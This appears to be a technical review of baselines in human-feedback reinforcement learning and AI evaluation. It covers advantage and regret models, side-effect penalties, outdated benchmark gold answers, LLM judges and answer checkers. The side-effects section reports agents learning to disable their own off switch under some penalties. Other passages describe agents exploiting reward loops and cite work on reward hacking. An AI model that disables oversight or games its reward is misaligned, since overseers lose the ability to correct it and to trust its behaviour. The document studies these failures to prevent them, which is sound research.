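### Feedback mistaken for a fixed reward

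An algorithm designed for fixed scores will go wrong when scores decline in that way. TAMER, an older method, treats each score as a sample of a fixed reward for an action in a situation, and picks the action with the highest estimated reward. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They gave many quick rewards for staying, then trained the robot to drive forward. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and they rewarded it once more. It then drove forward. If its estimates had been 10 for staying and 6 for driving, a single reward of 1, though meant as praise, could have lowered the estimate for staying to 5, below the estimate for driving.

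Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. It changes the agent's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where f is the feedback, α sets the size of the change, π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback always strengthens an action, even if earlier feedback was larger.

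COACH learned five robot behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them and failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler behaviours. However, the trainer was one of the researchers, and deliberately varied and tapered the feedback as COACH assumes. The comparison is good evidence that a mismatch between trainer and algorithm harms learning, but little evidence of how COACH would do with a trainer who scores each action on its own merits.

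Treating feedback as a fixed reward can also create reward cycles, which earlier researchers had observed. If a trainer gives the dog +10 for stepping off a green square and −5 for stepping back onto it, the dog gains 5 points from every round trip and has no reason to go to the yellow square.

One way around the problem is to use an algorithm that works under several interpretations of the feedback. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward, a label marking an action as correct or incorrect, and the advantage. They found that the original COACH can learn the wrong behaviour because it ignores discounting, which reduces the value of later rewards. If each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 30%, 5 points now are worth more than 8 points two steps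 later (8 × 0.7² = 3.9), but COACH would still favour the 8. Shah and colleagues proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges under all three kinds of feedback. However, each proof assumes that the trainer sticks to one kind, and real trainers may not.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked at drift within a single training session. They used data from 50 people who had rated agents in three video games moment by moment on a scale from −1 to 1. Nearly identical pieces of play often received very different ratings at different times. Ji and Chen attribute this to people rewarding an agent for exploring at first and later expecting it to go straight for the goal. Their plots can't rule out inattention or fatigue, which would also scatter the ratings.

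Ji and Chen correct for changing expectations by comparing ratings only within 5-second windows. Suppose a rating is the quality of the play minus what the person currently expects. Play with qualities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets ratings of 0.5 and 0.3 when the expectation is 0.1, but −0.1 and −0.3 when it has risen to 0.7. The difference is 0.2 both times, so the expectation cancels out if it stays constant within the window. When the evaluators were the 15 people who had scored best on cognitive tests, agents trained on these comparisons did better in all three games than agents trained on the raw ratings. With all 50 people, they did slightly worse in one game until Ji and Chen combined the evaluators' separate reward models by a vote. Performance also dropped when they removed the windows, which supports the idea that ratings from distant moments don't share a baseline.

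A 2026 review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), likewise treats trainers' feedback as an advantage rather than a reward. Some current algorithms calculate the "better than usual" reading themselves. *ARISE* (2026) describes a method that trains agents partly on rubric verdicts, and rescales each verdict against other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (verdict − mean verdict) / (standard deviation + a tiny constant)

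If 2 of 8 attempts meet a criterion, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives a pass a value of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73. If 6 of 8 meet it, a pass has a value of about 0.58. If all 8 meet it, the criterion has no effect on training. The grader judges each attempt on its own, but the same verdict can count three times as much in one group as in another.

### Total reward or regret

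Many developers collect comparisons instead of scores. People watch two short clips of behaviour and choose the better one, and an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain their choices. This common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) requires an assumption about what people compare.

The usual assumption is total reward, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead, which is the shortfall from the best available behaviour. Suppose one delivery van starts where it could earn at most 10 points and earns 8, while another starts where it could earn at most 5 and earns 5. The first has the higher total, but it has a regret of 2 and the second has a regret of 0. Both models turn the difference into a probability with the logistic function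 σ:

- By total reward, people choose the first van with probability σ(8 − 5), or 95%.
- By regret, they choose it with probability σ(0 − 2), or 12%.

If both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no luck, the best possible total is the same for both and the two standards agree. They can come apart when a clip stops early. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher total reward so far, because only the second has touched the wall. To include what happens next, regret without luck is

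regret = V*(start) − (total reward + V*(end))

where V* is the best total available from that point on. The first car's prospects get much worse during the clip, so its regret is high.

Knox and colleagues tested which standard people use by teaching participants a delivery game and asking them to compare pairs of clips. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and received a small penalty for each move. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

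Each model's loss measures how well it predicted people's choices, with lower being better. A coin toss has a loss of 0.69, total reward had 0.62 and regret had 0.57, which means they gave people's actual choices probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret did better but left most of the uncertainty. Some of this is unavoidable, because participants could also answer that two clips were equally good. More direct evidence is that, among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to choose the clip that did more for the van's prospects.

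Both models always produced a near-optimal agent when given large sets of preferences, but the regret model did so more often than the other model when the sets were small.

Using total reward also leaves the zero point unknown, because the comparisons don't show where it is. Suppose two clips each have three steps, and the agent loses 1 point per step. If it earned 1 point per step instead, both totals would rise by 6 and the difference between them would stay the same, so the model would predict the same choices. But an agent that had hurried to the goal to limit its losses would now avoid the goal forever to keep earning points.

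Learning from human preferences can go wrong when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, showed that the algorithm then learns each action's advantage relative to the best action and treats it as reward. This advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for every other. An agent that maximises the exact values still takes the best actions, but learned values can be off by a constant. Suppose a step towards the goal should be worth 0 and a step away from it −2, but the algorithm learns 1.5 and −0.5. The agent then earns 1 point for each round trip, so it goes back and forth and never reaches the goal.

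Researchers compared agents that used the learned values as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest value, and performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, they could tell which agent would do better from whether the task called for finishing and whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total. Mistaking the learned values for rewards is therefore often harmless, but when it does harm, it pushes the agent towards or away from ending the task.

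For chatbots, the two standards mostly coincide because people usually compare single responses. According to the 2023 study, developers who assume total reward also have to ignore the later turns of a conversation. If they assume regret instead, they can run the same code without ignoring those turns, because the learned value of a response already accounts for them. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to models that reason in steps, arguing that people judge an unfinished answer by where it seems to be heading and how it compares with the best alternative.

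Researchers still use several standards. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats total reward and regret as the two mainstream models. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the reward so far plus the expected future reward. This sum would favour the van with 8 points because it doesn't subtract what was possible at the start. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model in between, partly because regret assumes that people can estimate how good the best action would have been.

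The choice of baseline matters even in studies without human graders. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates people's choices from the change in expected reward, because choices simulated from total reward don't match human ones. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) tries simulated ratings based on the gap from an expert's behaviour. An algorithm that does well with one of these simulated graders may do worse with people who use another baseline.

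### Telling people which standard to use

If people's standard doesn't match the algorithm's, developers can change the algorithm or try to change how people make comparisons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested the second approach in a similar delivery game.

| What the researchers changed | Shift towards total reward | Shift towards regret |
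|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's total reward or regret | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate it | Significant | Significant |
| Taught it in one game, then tested in another | Significant | None |
| Reworded the question | Small but significant | Small, not significant |

Displaying the figures worked even though nobody told participants to use them. It isn't practical outside an experiment, because a developer who could calculate the figures would already have the reward function. Teaching is practical, but participants who had learned to calculate regret didn't apply it in a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, and note that the preferences of people without instruction were already fairly close to what regret would predict, which left less room for a shift.

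Rewording the question is the easiest option and the closest to editing a rubric. The researchers changed the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", to ask which path had "better immediate outcomes" when they wanted people to choose by total reward, and which reflected "better decision-making" when they wanted people to choose by regret. Each group had only nine people, and the statistical tests count every choice separately, so they may understate how much the result depends on who took part.

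In a version of the game with random tunnels, where a good decision could end badly, the researchers also asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would take luck into account. The question did not move people significantly in that direction, but it did move them significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck. A rubric writer who adds a phrase to set one baseline could likewise end up setting a different one.

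People taught the total-reward standard followed it, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse than those learned from the untaught group's choices. The researchers attributed this to gaps in what total-reward comparisons can reveal.

### Side effects compared with what

Reward functions written by hand need baselines too, especially if they penalise side effects. A robot that carries a box across a room shouldn't break a vase on the way, and designers can't list everything it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a general penalty:

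reward received = task reward − β · d(current state, baseline state)

The function d measures how far the world is from the baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline could be the world as it was when the robot started, as it would be now if the robot had never acted, or as it would be now if the robot had done nothing in only its latest step. Krakovna and colleagues call the last option stepwise inaction.

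Two of their test cases combine into one that separates all three. A conveyor belt in a restaurant carries a vase and two dishes of sushi. If the robot does nothing, customers eat the sushi, and the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks. The robot's task is to take the vase off the belt. It does so and then waits while the customers eat. Let d be the number of objects whose condition differs from the baseline:

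| Baseline | State of the baseline world | Penalty after the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Vase whole, both dishes full | 2 |
| Inaction from the start | Vase broken, both dishes eaten | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction | Vase whole, both dishes eaten | 0 |

Two reviewers who had to count the robot's side effects could disagree in the same way after watching the same recording.

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi away before anyone eats it. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the robot can collect its reward for saving the vase and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Stepwise inaction removes both incentives, because the robot is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change. The designer still has to include delayed effects. Otherwise the robot would face no penalty for putting a vase on the belt, since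 the vase breaks in a later step, when the robot is idle.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small simulated worlds, scoring 1 for desired behaviour and 0 for undesired behaviour. Without any penalty, agents scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three ways of measuring deviation from it reduced the sushi score to 0. With inaction from the start as the baseline, five of eight versions of the penalty made the agent put the vase back. A penalty with the wrong baseline was therefore worse than no penalty. Stepwise inaction did well in both worlds with every deviation measure.

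Doing nothing for a moment isn't always the best baseline. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, and spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty compared with a crash. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but a designer would need to find a similar default for every task. The starting state can also be a useful baseline. In a test where the agent could disable its own off switch, none of the penalties that used the starting state led it to do so, while three of the eight that used inaction from the start did.

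Later methods still leave the choice of baseline to the designer. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares the same three baselines and chooses stepwise inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a penalty for changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals, measured against a designated baseline action.

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is the rate of harm compared with a reference action, which the designer either specifies or takes from an existing policy. Suppose surgery leaves 10 patients in 100 worse off than no treatment would, but 30 in 100 worse off than drugs would. The penalty for surgery is three times as large if the reference action is to prescribe drugs rather than to give no treatment.

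Inaction can also be the wrong baseline for judging how well an agent performs. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that research on side effects uses its baselines to measure impact, not performance. For performance, it discusses a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human, which uses the expected result of handing over every decision as the baseline.

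## Dates in questions, gold answers and judges

"What is the most populated country?" has no fixed answer. SelfAware, a benchmark released in 2023, stores China as the gold answer, but by 2025 the right answer was India. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, use this question to show how a model can lose marks for being up to date. Whether "India" deserves a mark depends on four dates:

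- when somebody wrote the question
- the date the question asks about
- when somebody stored the gold answer
- the last date the judge knows about, which for an LLM is roughly where its training data end

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a*(φ, t) to denote the recorded answer to a question φ at time t. The correct answer is the value of a* on the date the question asks about. A gold answer that was correct when it was stored is the value on the storage date, and a judge that relies on memory uses roughly the value at the end of its training data. These three values can differ if the fact changes over time, so a grader can make a mistake by using the value for the wrong date.

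Every answer in this table is correct for the date the question refers to. For the last column, we assume that the judge applies the latest fact available to it, even to a question about the past.

| Date asked about | Answer | Gold answer | Judge's knowledge ends | Grader that follows the gold answer | Judge that follows its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | India | China, stored 2023 | 2025 | Fails it | Passes it |
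| 2025 | India | India, stored 2025 | 2021 | Passes it | Fails it |
| 2021 | China | China, stored 2023 | 2025 | Passes it | Fails it |
| 2021 | China | India, stored 2025 | 2025 | Fails it | Fails it |

When a question doesn't state a date, the date it was written matters, because "is" could refer to that date or to the day a model answers. Suppose a question written in 2018 asks which country is the most populous. A grader who takes "is" to mean the day of writing expects China, while one who takes it to mean the day of answering expects India. Their disagreement is spurious, and adding "in 2025" to the question would end it.

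*Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions* (Piryani et al., 2024) calls undated questions one of the most common kinds of ambiguity, and provides a hand-labelled set of 8,162 questions from existing datasets. According to *How often do Answers Change?* (2026), early benchmarks such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions assume that answers stay the same. The fix can take very little work. For example, *TempTabQA* (2023), a set of questions about tables, told its annotators to treat December 2022 as the current month.

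### How benchmarks age

Jiang and colleagues measured how many gold answers had gone out of date in five popular benchmarks. They used an LLM to pick out the time-sensitive items, searched Wikipedia and the web for the current answers, and compared these with the gold answers and with the responses of eight models. Two of the three measures they define are:

drift score = (items whose gold answer differs from the current answer) / (all time-sensitive items)

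misleading rate = (items where the model gives the current answer and the gold answer differs) / (all time-sensitive items)

Suppose a benchmark has 200 time-sensitive items, 60 of them with outdated gold answers, and a model gives the current answer to 24 of those 60. The drift score, the share of items with outdated gold answers, is 30%. The misleading rate, the share of items where the model loses marks for giving the current answer, is 12%. The misleading rate is easy to misread because it is a share of all 200 items, while the model lost marks on 40% of the outdated ones.

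| Benchmark | Released | Drift score, July 2025 | Highest misleading rate of the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 22% |

Age alone doesn't explain the differences, since the benchmarks with the highest and lowest drift came out in the same year.

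These are shares of the time-sensitive items only. If one item in ten were time-sensitive, a drift score of 24% would mean 2.4% of the whole benchmark was out of date. Annotators also checked 105 of the current answers retrieved by the search, and about 90% accurately reflected the evidence it had found. An error rate of 10.5% can inflate measured drift a lot, because a wrong "current" answer usually makes a good gold answer look outdated. With a true drift of 15%, the measured drift would be about 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.105, or 24%, which is the figure for Natural Questions.

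Two of the results look suspicious. BoolQ's questions are yes-or-no, so even random "current" answers would contradict only about half of its gold answers, and the 64% figure probably includes some retrieval or matching errors. On Natural Questions, the highest misleading rate (24.06%) almost equals the drift score (24.19%), which would mean that GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, gave the current answer to nearly every outdated item. GPT-4o mini also extracted the current answers from the search results, so some of these matches may be shared errors.

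BoolQ also comes with a passage for each question. Without the passages, the answers of the model Qwen2.5-7B matched the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the gold answers. With the passages, they matched the gold answers 12.2 points more often. Jiang and colleagues treat this as harm done by outdated passages. But a reader who has just seen a passage may reasonably take the question to be about the time of the passage, in which case the gold answer isn't outdated.

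When the question does mean "now", an outdated gold answer makes the grader wrong without causing disagreement, because an answer checker gives everyone who runs the benchmark the same mistaken verdict. Two evaluators would disagree only if one of them had updated the gold answers.

Medical benchmarks can age quickly because guidelines change several times a year. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an expert audit of MedGUIDE, a benchmark based on American cancer guidelines. The audit found that 92.2% of the liver-cancer questions still agreed with the latest guideline, but only 43.8% of the lung-cancer questions did. On the lung-cancer questions, every model the researchers had trained on updated knowledge scored below the original model. A developer who looked only at that score would conclude that the training had failed.

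A gold answer can also be out of date when it is stored. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) has 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, including one on how long a teenager needs preventive treatment after rheumatic fever. The gold answer, taken from a 2017 review, was 10 years or until age 21. The national guideline had changed in 2020 to at least 5 years or until age 21, whichever is longer. The benchmark marked 19 of 28 models wrong for giving the current rule and 8 right for giving the old one, until Epstein corrected the gold answer in October 2026.

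Each item in AusClinBench records when Epstein consulted the source and when the rule took effect, along with a quotation that a program can recheck against the source. That check catches changes to the source, but it wouldn't catch this error, because the 2017 review still contains the same sentence.

### When the judge's knowledge conflicts with the gold answer

Unlike an answer checker, which can only follow the gold answer, an LLM judge may follow its own knowledge instead. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by giving them false gold answers. Each question had one response that matched the true gold answer and one that matched the false one. A judge that follows its instructions should grade against whichever gold answer it sees, so when it sees the false one, it should pass the response that matches it and fail the other.

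The false answers were either random or plausible. For example, when the true answer to a question about the best goalkeeper was Gianluigi Buffon, the plausible false answer was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and the random one was Joyce John II, who wasn't a footballer. The table gives accuracy with the true and then the false gold answer, on science questions (SciQ) and questions about current facts (FreshQA).

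| Judge | SciQ, random | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5%, 49.8% | 97.1%, 64.3% | 98.0%, 89.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0%, 36.2% | 96.5%, 70.3% | 98.8%, 97.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6%, 49.3% | 98.1%, 69.7% | 98.9%, 97.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0%, 85.2% | 97.7%, 93.9% | 98.8%, 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6%, 95.3% | 97.6%, 95.1% | 100%, 99.7% |

Half of the responses should have passed, so GPT-4o did no better than chance on the science questions. The judges' most common error was rejecting a response that matched the gold answer they were given, and their own knowledge seems to be the cause. When Lee and colleagues replaced the gold answer with the judge's own wrong answer to the question, accuracy barely fell.

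Outdated gold answers are probably less of a problem for these judges than random ones. "China" was once correct, so it is more like a plausible replacement than a random one. Accuracy also dropped less for fast-changing facts than for stable ones, perhaps because the judges were less confident about the fast-changing ones. GPT-5, the newest judge in the study, nearly always followed the gold answer.

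But a judge that follows an outdated gold answer repeats its error. If the gold answer is China and the question is about 2025, that judge wrongly fails "India", while a judge that overrules the gold answer correctly passes it. Evaluators still have good reason to prefer a judge that follows the gold answer, because they can correct the gold answer once they find the error. If a judge sometimes overrules the gold answer, they can't tell from the score which standard it applied to which item.

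Lee and colleagues measured each judge against a known correct verdict, so their results show errors by individual judges. The results also suggest that GPT-4o and GPT-5 could disagree on the same answer, because one relies on its own knowledge and the other on the gold answer.

### The same answer on different dates

A judge can make mistakes even when the question states its date. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, built a test from 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The standards are numbered documents called RFCs (Requests for Comments), and the correct verdicts come from their publisher's index of which RFC replaced which.

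For each replacement they wrote four items. RFC 2821, for example, specified how computers send email from 2001 until RFC 5321 replaced it in 2008. With dates chosen here for illustration, the items look like this:

| Item | Question | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | As of 2015, which document specifies the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol? | RFC 2821 | No |
| Date control | As of 2005, which document specifies it? | RFC 2821 | Yes |
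| Control | As of 2015, which document specifies it? | RFC 5321 | Yes |
| Decoy | As of 2020, which document specifies the RPKI-to-Router protocol? | RFC 6810 | Yes, because RFC 8210 updated it without replacing it |

The fault and the date control differ only in the date, so together they test whether a reference point changes the grade. A judge that objects to every old document will catch all the faults but fail the date controls. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B did almost this. It caught 42 of the 48 faults, about as many as the best judges, but also objected to 43 of the 48 date controls, so it was right on 47 of 96 items. With two worked examples in the prompt, it objected to only 5 of the date controls.

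The four judges in the main test did much better. With only the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly objected to three date controls and the other three judges to none. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement. They counted a fault as caught only if the judge's reason was that a newer document had replaced the one in the answer.

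In practice, a judge may also get an amendment record, a list of which document replaced which. With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. These are the results for the 24 faults affected:

| Judge | Texts alone | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
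|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though the judges could still read both texts. The third column of results is the most relevant to unstated values. "No replacement recorded" was true but left open whether a replacement existed, and the judges mostly acted as if none did.

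The warning restored most of the lost catches for three judges but brought back false alarms. When the record read "in force", GPT-5.5 objected to none of the 48 decoys. With the warning, it objected to 8, the same number as with the texts alone. It seems to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two on each item.

A second random choice of 24 deletions gave similar results, with Gemini's catches falling from 22 to 4, although half of the deletions were the same as in the first choice. The test covers only one collection of documents, and 33 of the 48 replacements had nearly the same title as the document they replaced. Replacements with a different title were harder to spot from the texts. Contracts and laws, where an amendment may look nothing like the original, could give different results.

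The correct answers come from the publisher's index, so these are again mostly errors by single judges. But the incomplete record also made the judges disagree with each other. Given only the texts, Gemini and GPT-5.5 each missed one of the 24 faults, so they differed on at most two. When the record read "in force", Gemini caught one and GPT-5.5 caught nine, so they differed on at least eight.

Some of the objections to decoys may not be errors. All four judges objected to RFC 6810 in the example above, and RFC 8210 does describe a newer version of the protocol. Even with its date, the question "Which document specifies it?" could mean any document still in force or only the one for the latest version.

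### Where graders disagree

Fewer studies directly measure disagreement about dated answers. In *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), two LLM judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, graded the same responses against the same gold answers. The judges disagreed on up to 44.3% of responses to FreshQA and up to 20.3% of responses to TriviaQA, whose questions are older. The study doesn't show how much of this difference comes from dates and how much from other features of the questions.

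In one of their examples, the judge was plainly wrong. The question asked when the New England Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins. The gold answer was 24 November 2024 and the response gave 1 January 2023, but the judge passed it on the grounds that it matched the information provided. Both the question and the gold answer pointed to a later game. Both judges are now old, and newer ones may disagree less.

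When a law changes, the old answer can remain correct for earlier events. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote questions about German statutes in which the answer depends on the date of the facts. In one of them, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful, but it would have been lawful from 24 August that year, when an exception for traffic offences took effect.

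To check their LLM judge, Prior and colleagues had a legal expert independently score 192 answers to 48 questions. The expert and the judge agreed more on questions that required recently amended law (a kappa of 0.821) than on those that required the law before an amendment (0.696). The judge may have favoured the current law when grading answers about the old one, but they didn't test this, and the comparison relies on one expert and a small number of questions of each type. The facts also came with a date, and the judge had a reference answer based on the right version of the law, so the result is weak evidence that an unstated date caused the disagreement.

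In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) gave each of three LLM judges a list of the dates in the gold answer, which left the judges less to work out. Their benchmark covers customs rules in Bangladesh from 1969 to 2025. The judges report separately whether a response has the right dates and the right meaning, and a program calculates the score. If the gold answer has one date, a response scores 0 if its date is wrong, 0.5 if only the date is right, and 1 if both the date and the meaning are right. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) between 0.83 and 0.86. The researchers made no comparison without the list of dates, so its contribution is unknown.

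Two evaluators can also report different grades because the date in the prompt changed the model's answers. Many models receive today's date in a hidden part of the prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) varied only this date, on benchmarks whose questions have nothing to do with dates. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of items switched between correct and incorrect. Total accuracy moved by only about 2 percentage points because most of the switches cancelled out. None of the 11 evaluation tools they checked fixes the date by default.

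Zahran and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 to compare the answers each model gave under different dates. When the answers differed, GPT-5.4 preferred one of them in 61% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. It may have been consistent as a judge, since it was grading different answers.

A model can also use the date in the prompt to work out what "now" means in questions about current facts. *ViAdminShift* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models favoured the old office-holder for 4% to 10% of changes of office-holder, although they could recall the new one. Adding one line with the date corrected 61% to 81% of these cases. The same line might help an LLM judge grade a criterion such as "names the prime minister", but the experiment tested only models that answer questions.

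## Units, tolerances and boundaries

A question can specify its date and still leave open how to read the number in the answer. Suppose a question asks how much of a tank a pump fills in an hour, the gold answer is "12.5%", and a model replies "0.125". Most people would accept the reply, but an answer checker accepts it only if the programmer allowed for it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on checker errors, describe three steps:

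1. The checker extracts the final answer from the response, often from a box that the prompt told the model to use.
2. It normalises both answers, which means putting them into a common form, for example by removing spaces. Here the programmer has to decide whether to delete a unit, convert it or keep it, and whether "12.5%" becomes 12.5 or 0.125.
3. It compares the two answers as strings of characters, as numbers or as algebraic expressions. For numbers, the programmer has to choose a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as correct.

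With "12.5%" as the gold answer, three ways of handling the percent sign give these verdicts:

| Response | Delete the sign | Divide by 100 | Delete the sign, allow a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 12.5 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 0.125 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 1,250 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Some checkers use the third rule to avoid choosing between the first two. It also accepts 1,250, which is wrong on any reading.

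Published grading instructions conflict in the same way. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) tells its verifier to treat "16" and "16km" as a match. A rule in *AutoVerifier* (2026) accepts "6.79" for "6.79 Nm" (newton metres) only if the question supplies the unit. The LLM judge for finance questions in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) must treat the unit of a bare "1.9" as ambiguous and give no credit for it, even if the question asks for a percentage.

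Grading financial answers involves many such decisions. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) rewrote the official grader of MultiHiertt, a benchmark about financial reports, after finding problems with signs, units and precision. By default, the new grader checks money to the nearest whole unit requested, per-share amounts to two decimal places and percentages to one. It also allows unit conversions that the financial context supports.

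Strict format rules may affect few grades. A task in *VADE* (2026) asked for one decimal place, so the grader failed a response for writing "108%" instead of "108.0%". Such borderline cases, including ones about rounding and page references, made up 2.8% of the failed answers.

Other checkers grade answers in ways that no reading of the question would justify. LegalBench, a legal benchmark, includes questions about how much tax somebody owes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that the checker for these questions deletes commas and decimal points before comparing amounts. If the gold answer is $5,000, the response "$5,000.00" becomes 500000 and fails, while "$50.00" becomes 5000 and passes. The checker also fails every response when the gold answer is zero.

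### An audit of four checkers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, separates bugs like these from differences in what checkers are designed to do. The audit, published in September, used no AI model or human graders. Xin used 43 rules to rewrite 4,990 gold answers, most of them from maths benchmarks. Four checkers then compared the rewrites with the originals, producing 307,420 verdicts.

Some rewrite rules can't change an answer's meaning, such as adding a full stop after a fraction, so a checker that rejects the result is wrong. Others are meant to change it, such as adding 1 to a number, and a checker should reject those results. A third group adds something that a checker may or may not be designed to handle. The table shows how often three of the checkers accepted these rewrites. The first two checkers are configurations of the same program, Math-Verify. LaTeX is a notation for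 typesetting mathematics.

| Form of the rewritten answer | Items | Math-Verify, plain expressions | Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | DeepSeek-Math string normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit at the end | 2,782 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Percent sign | 20 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Scientific notation | 326 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Inside a box | 19,952 | 8.0% | 75.1% | 0% |
| After "The answer is" | 9,980 | 28.2% | 39.6% | 48.9% |

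The percent row rests on only 20 items, but the row for units is solid. (The fourth checker is missing because it returned no verdict on boxed answers or scientific notation.)

Xin classes these as differences of specification, not defects. In the audit, a checker saw the gold answer and the rewrite but no question. If the gold answer is "5" and the response is "5 cm", the response is right if the question asked for centimetres and wrong if it asked for metres. Neither verdict is provably an error, so the checker can only be judged against what its developers say it handles, which Xin calls its contract. Similarly, a program that only tidies up strings isn't at fault for failing to find an answer inside a box. Xin admits that deciding what each contract covers takes judgement, and published the list so that others can contest it.

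Two checkers with different rules for units can disagree about "5 cm" while both work as designed. A shared rule would end this disagreement, but Xin found the differences undocumented, and papers rarely report their checker's configuration. As a result, two laboratories could publish different accuracies for the same responses without knowing why.

The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that kept the meaning and fell within their declared scope, and units were not the main cause of the failures. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures for the default version of Math-Verify, 74.1% for the plain-expression version and 50.3% for the string normaliser. For the fourth checker they caused 17.5%, while unreduced fractions, on which it returned no verdict, caused 52.0%.

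The design of the audit inflates these shares, because at least half of the tests in each checker's scope were about whitespace and punctuation, so failure rates are a fairer comparison. The default version of Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and only about 3% of the others, so they are its weak point. The string normaliser rejected 4.4% of them and about 5% of the others. Real models don't produce all the tested forms equally often, so the audit can't show how much any benchmark score would change.

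### Relative and absolute tolerance

The fourth checker is a cascade. It first compares the answers as strings, then as numbers, then as algebraic expressions. For numbers it uses a relative tolerance of 0.0001, which means that it accepts a response a for a gold answer g if

|a − g| / |g| ≤ 0.0001

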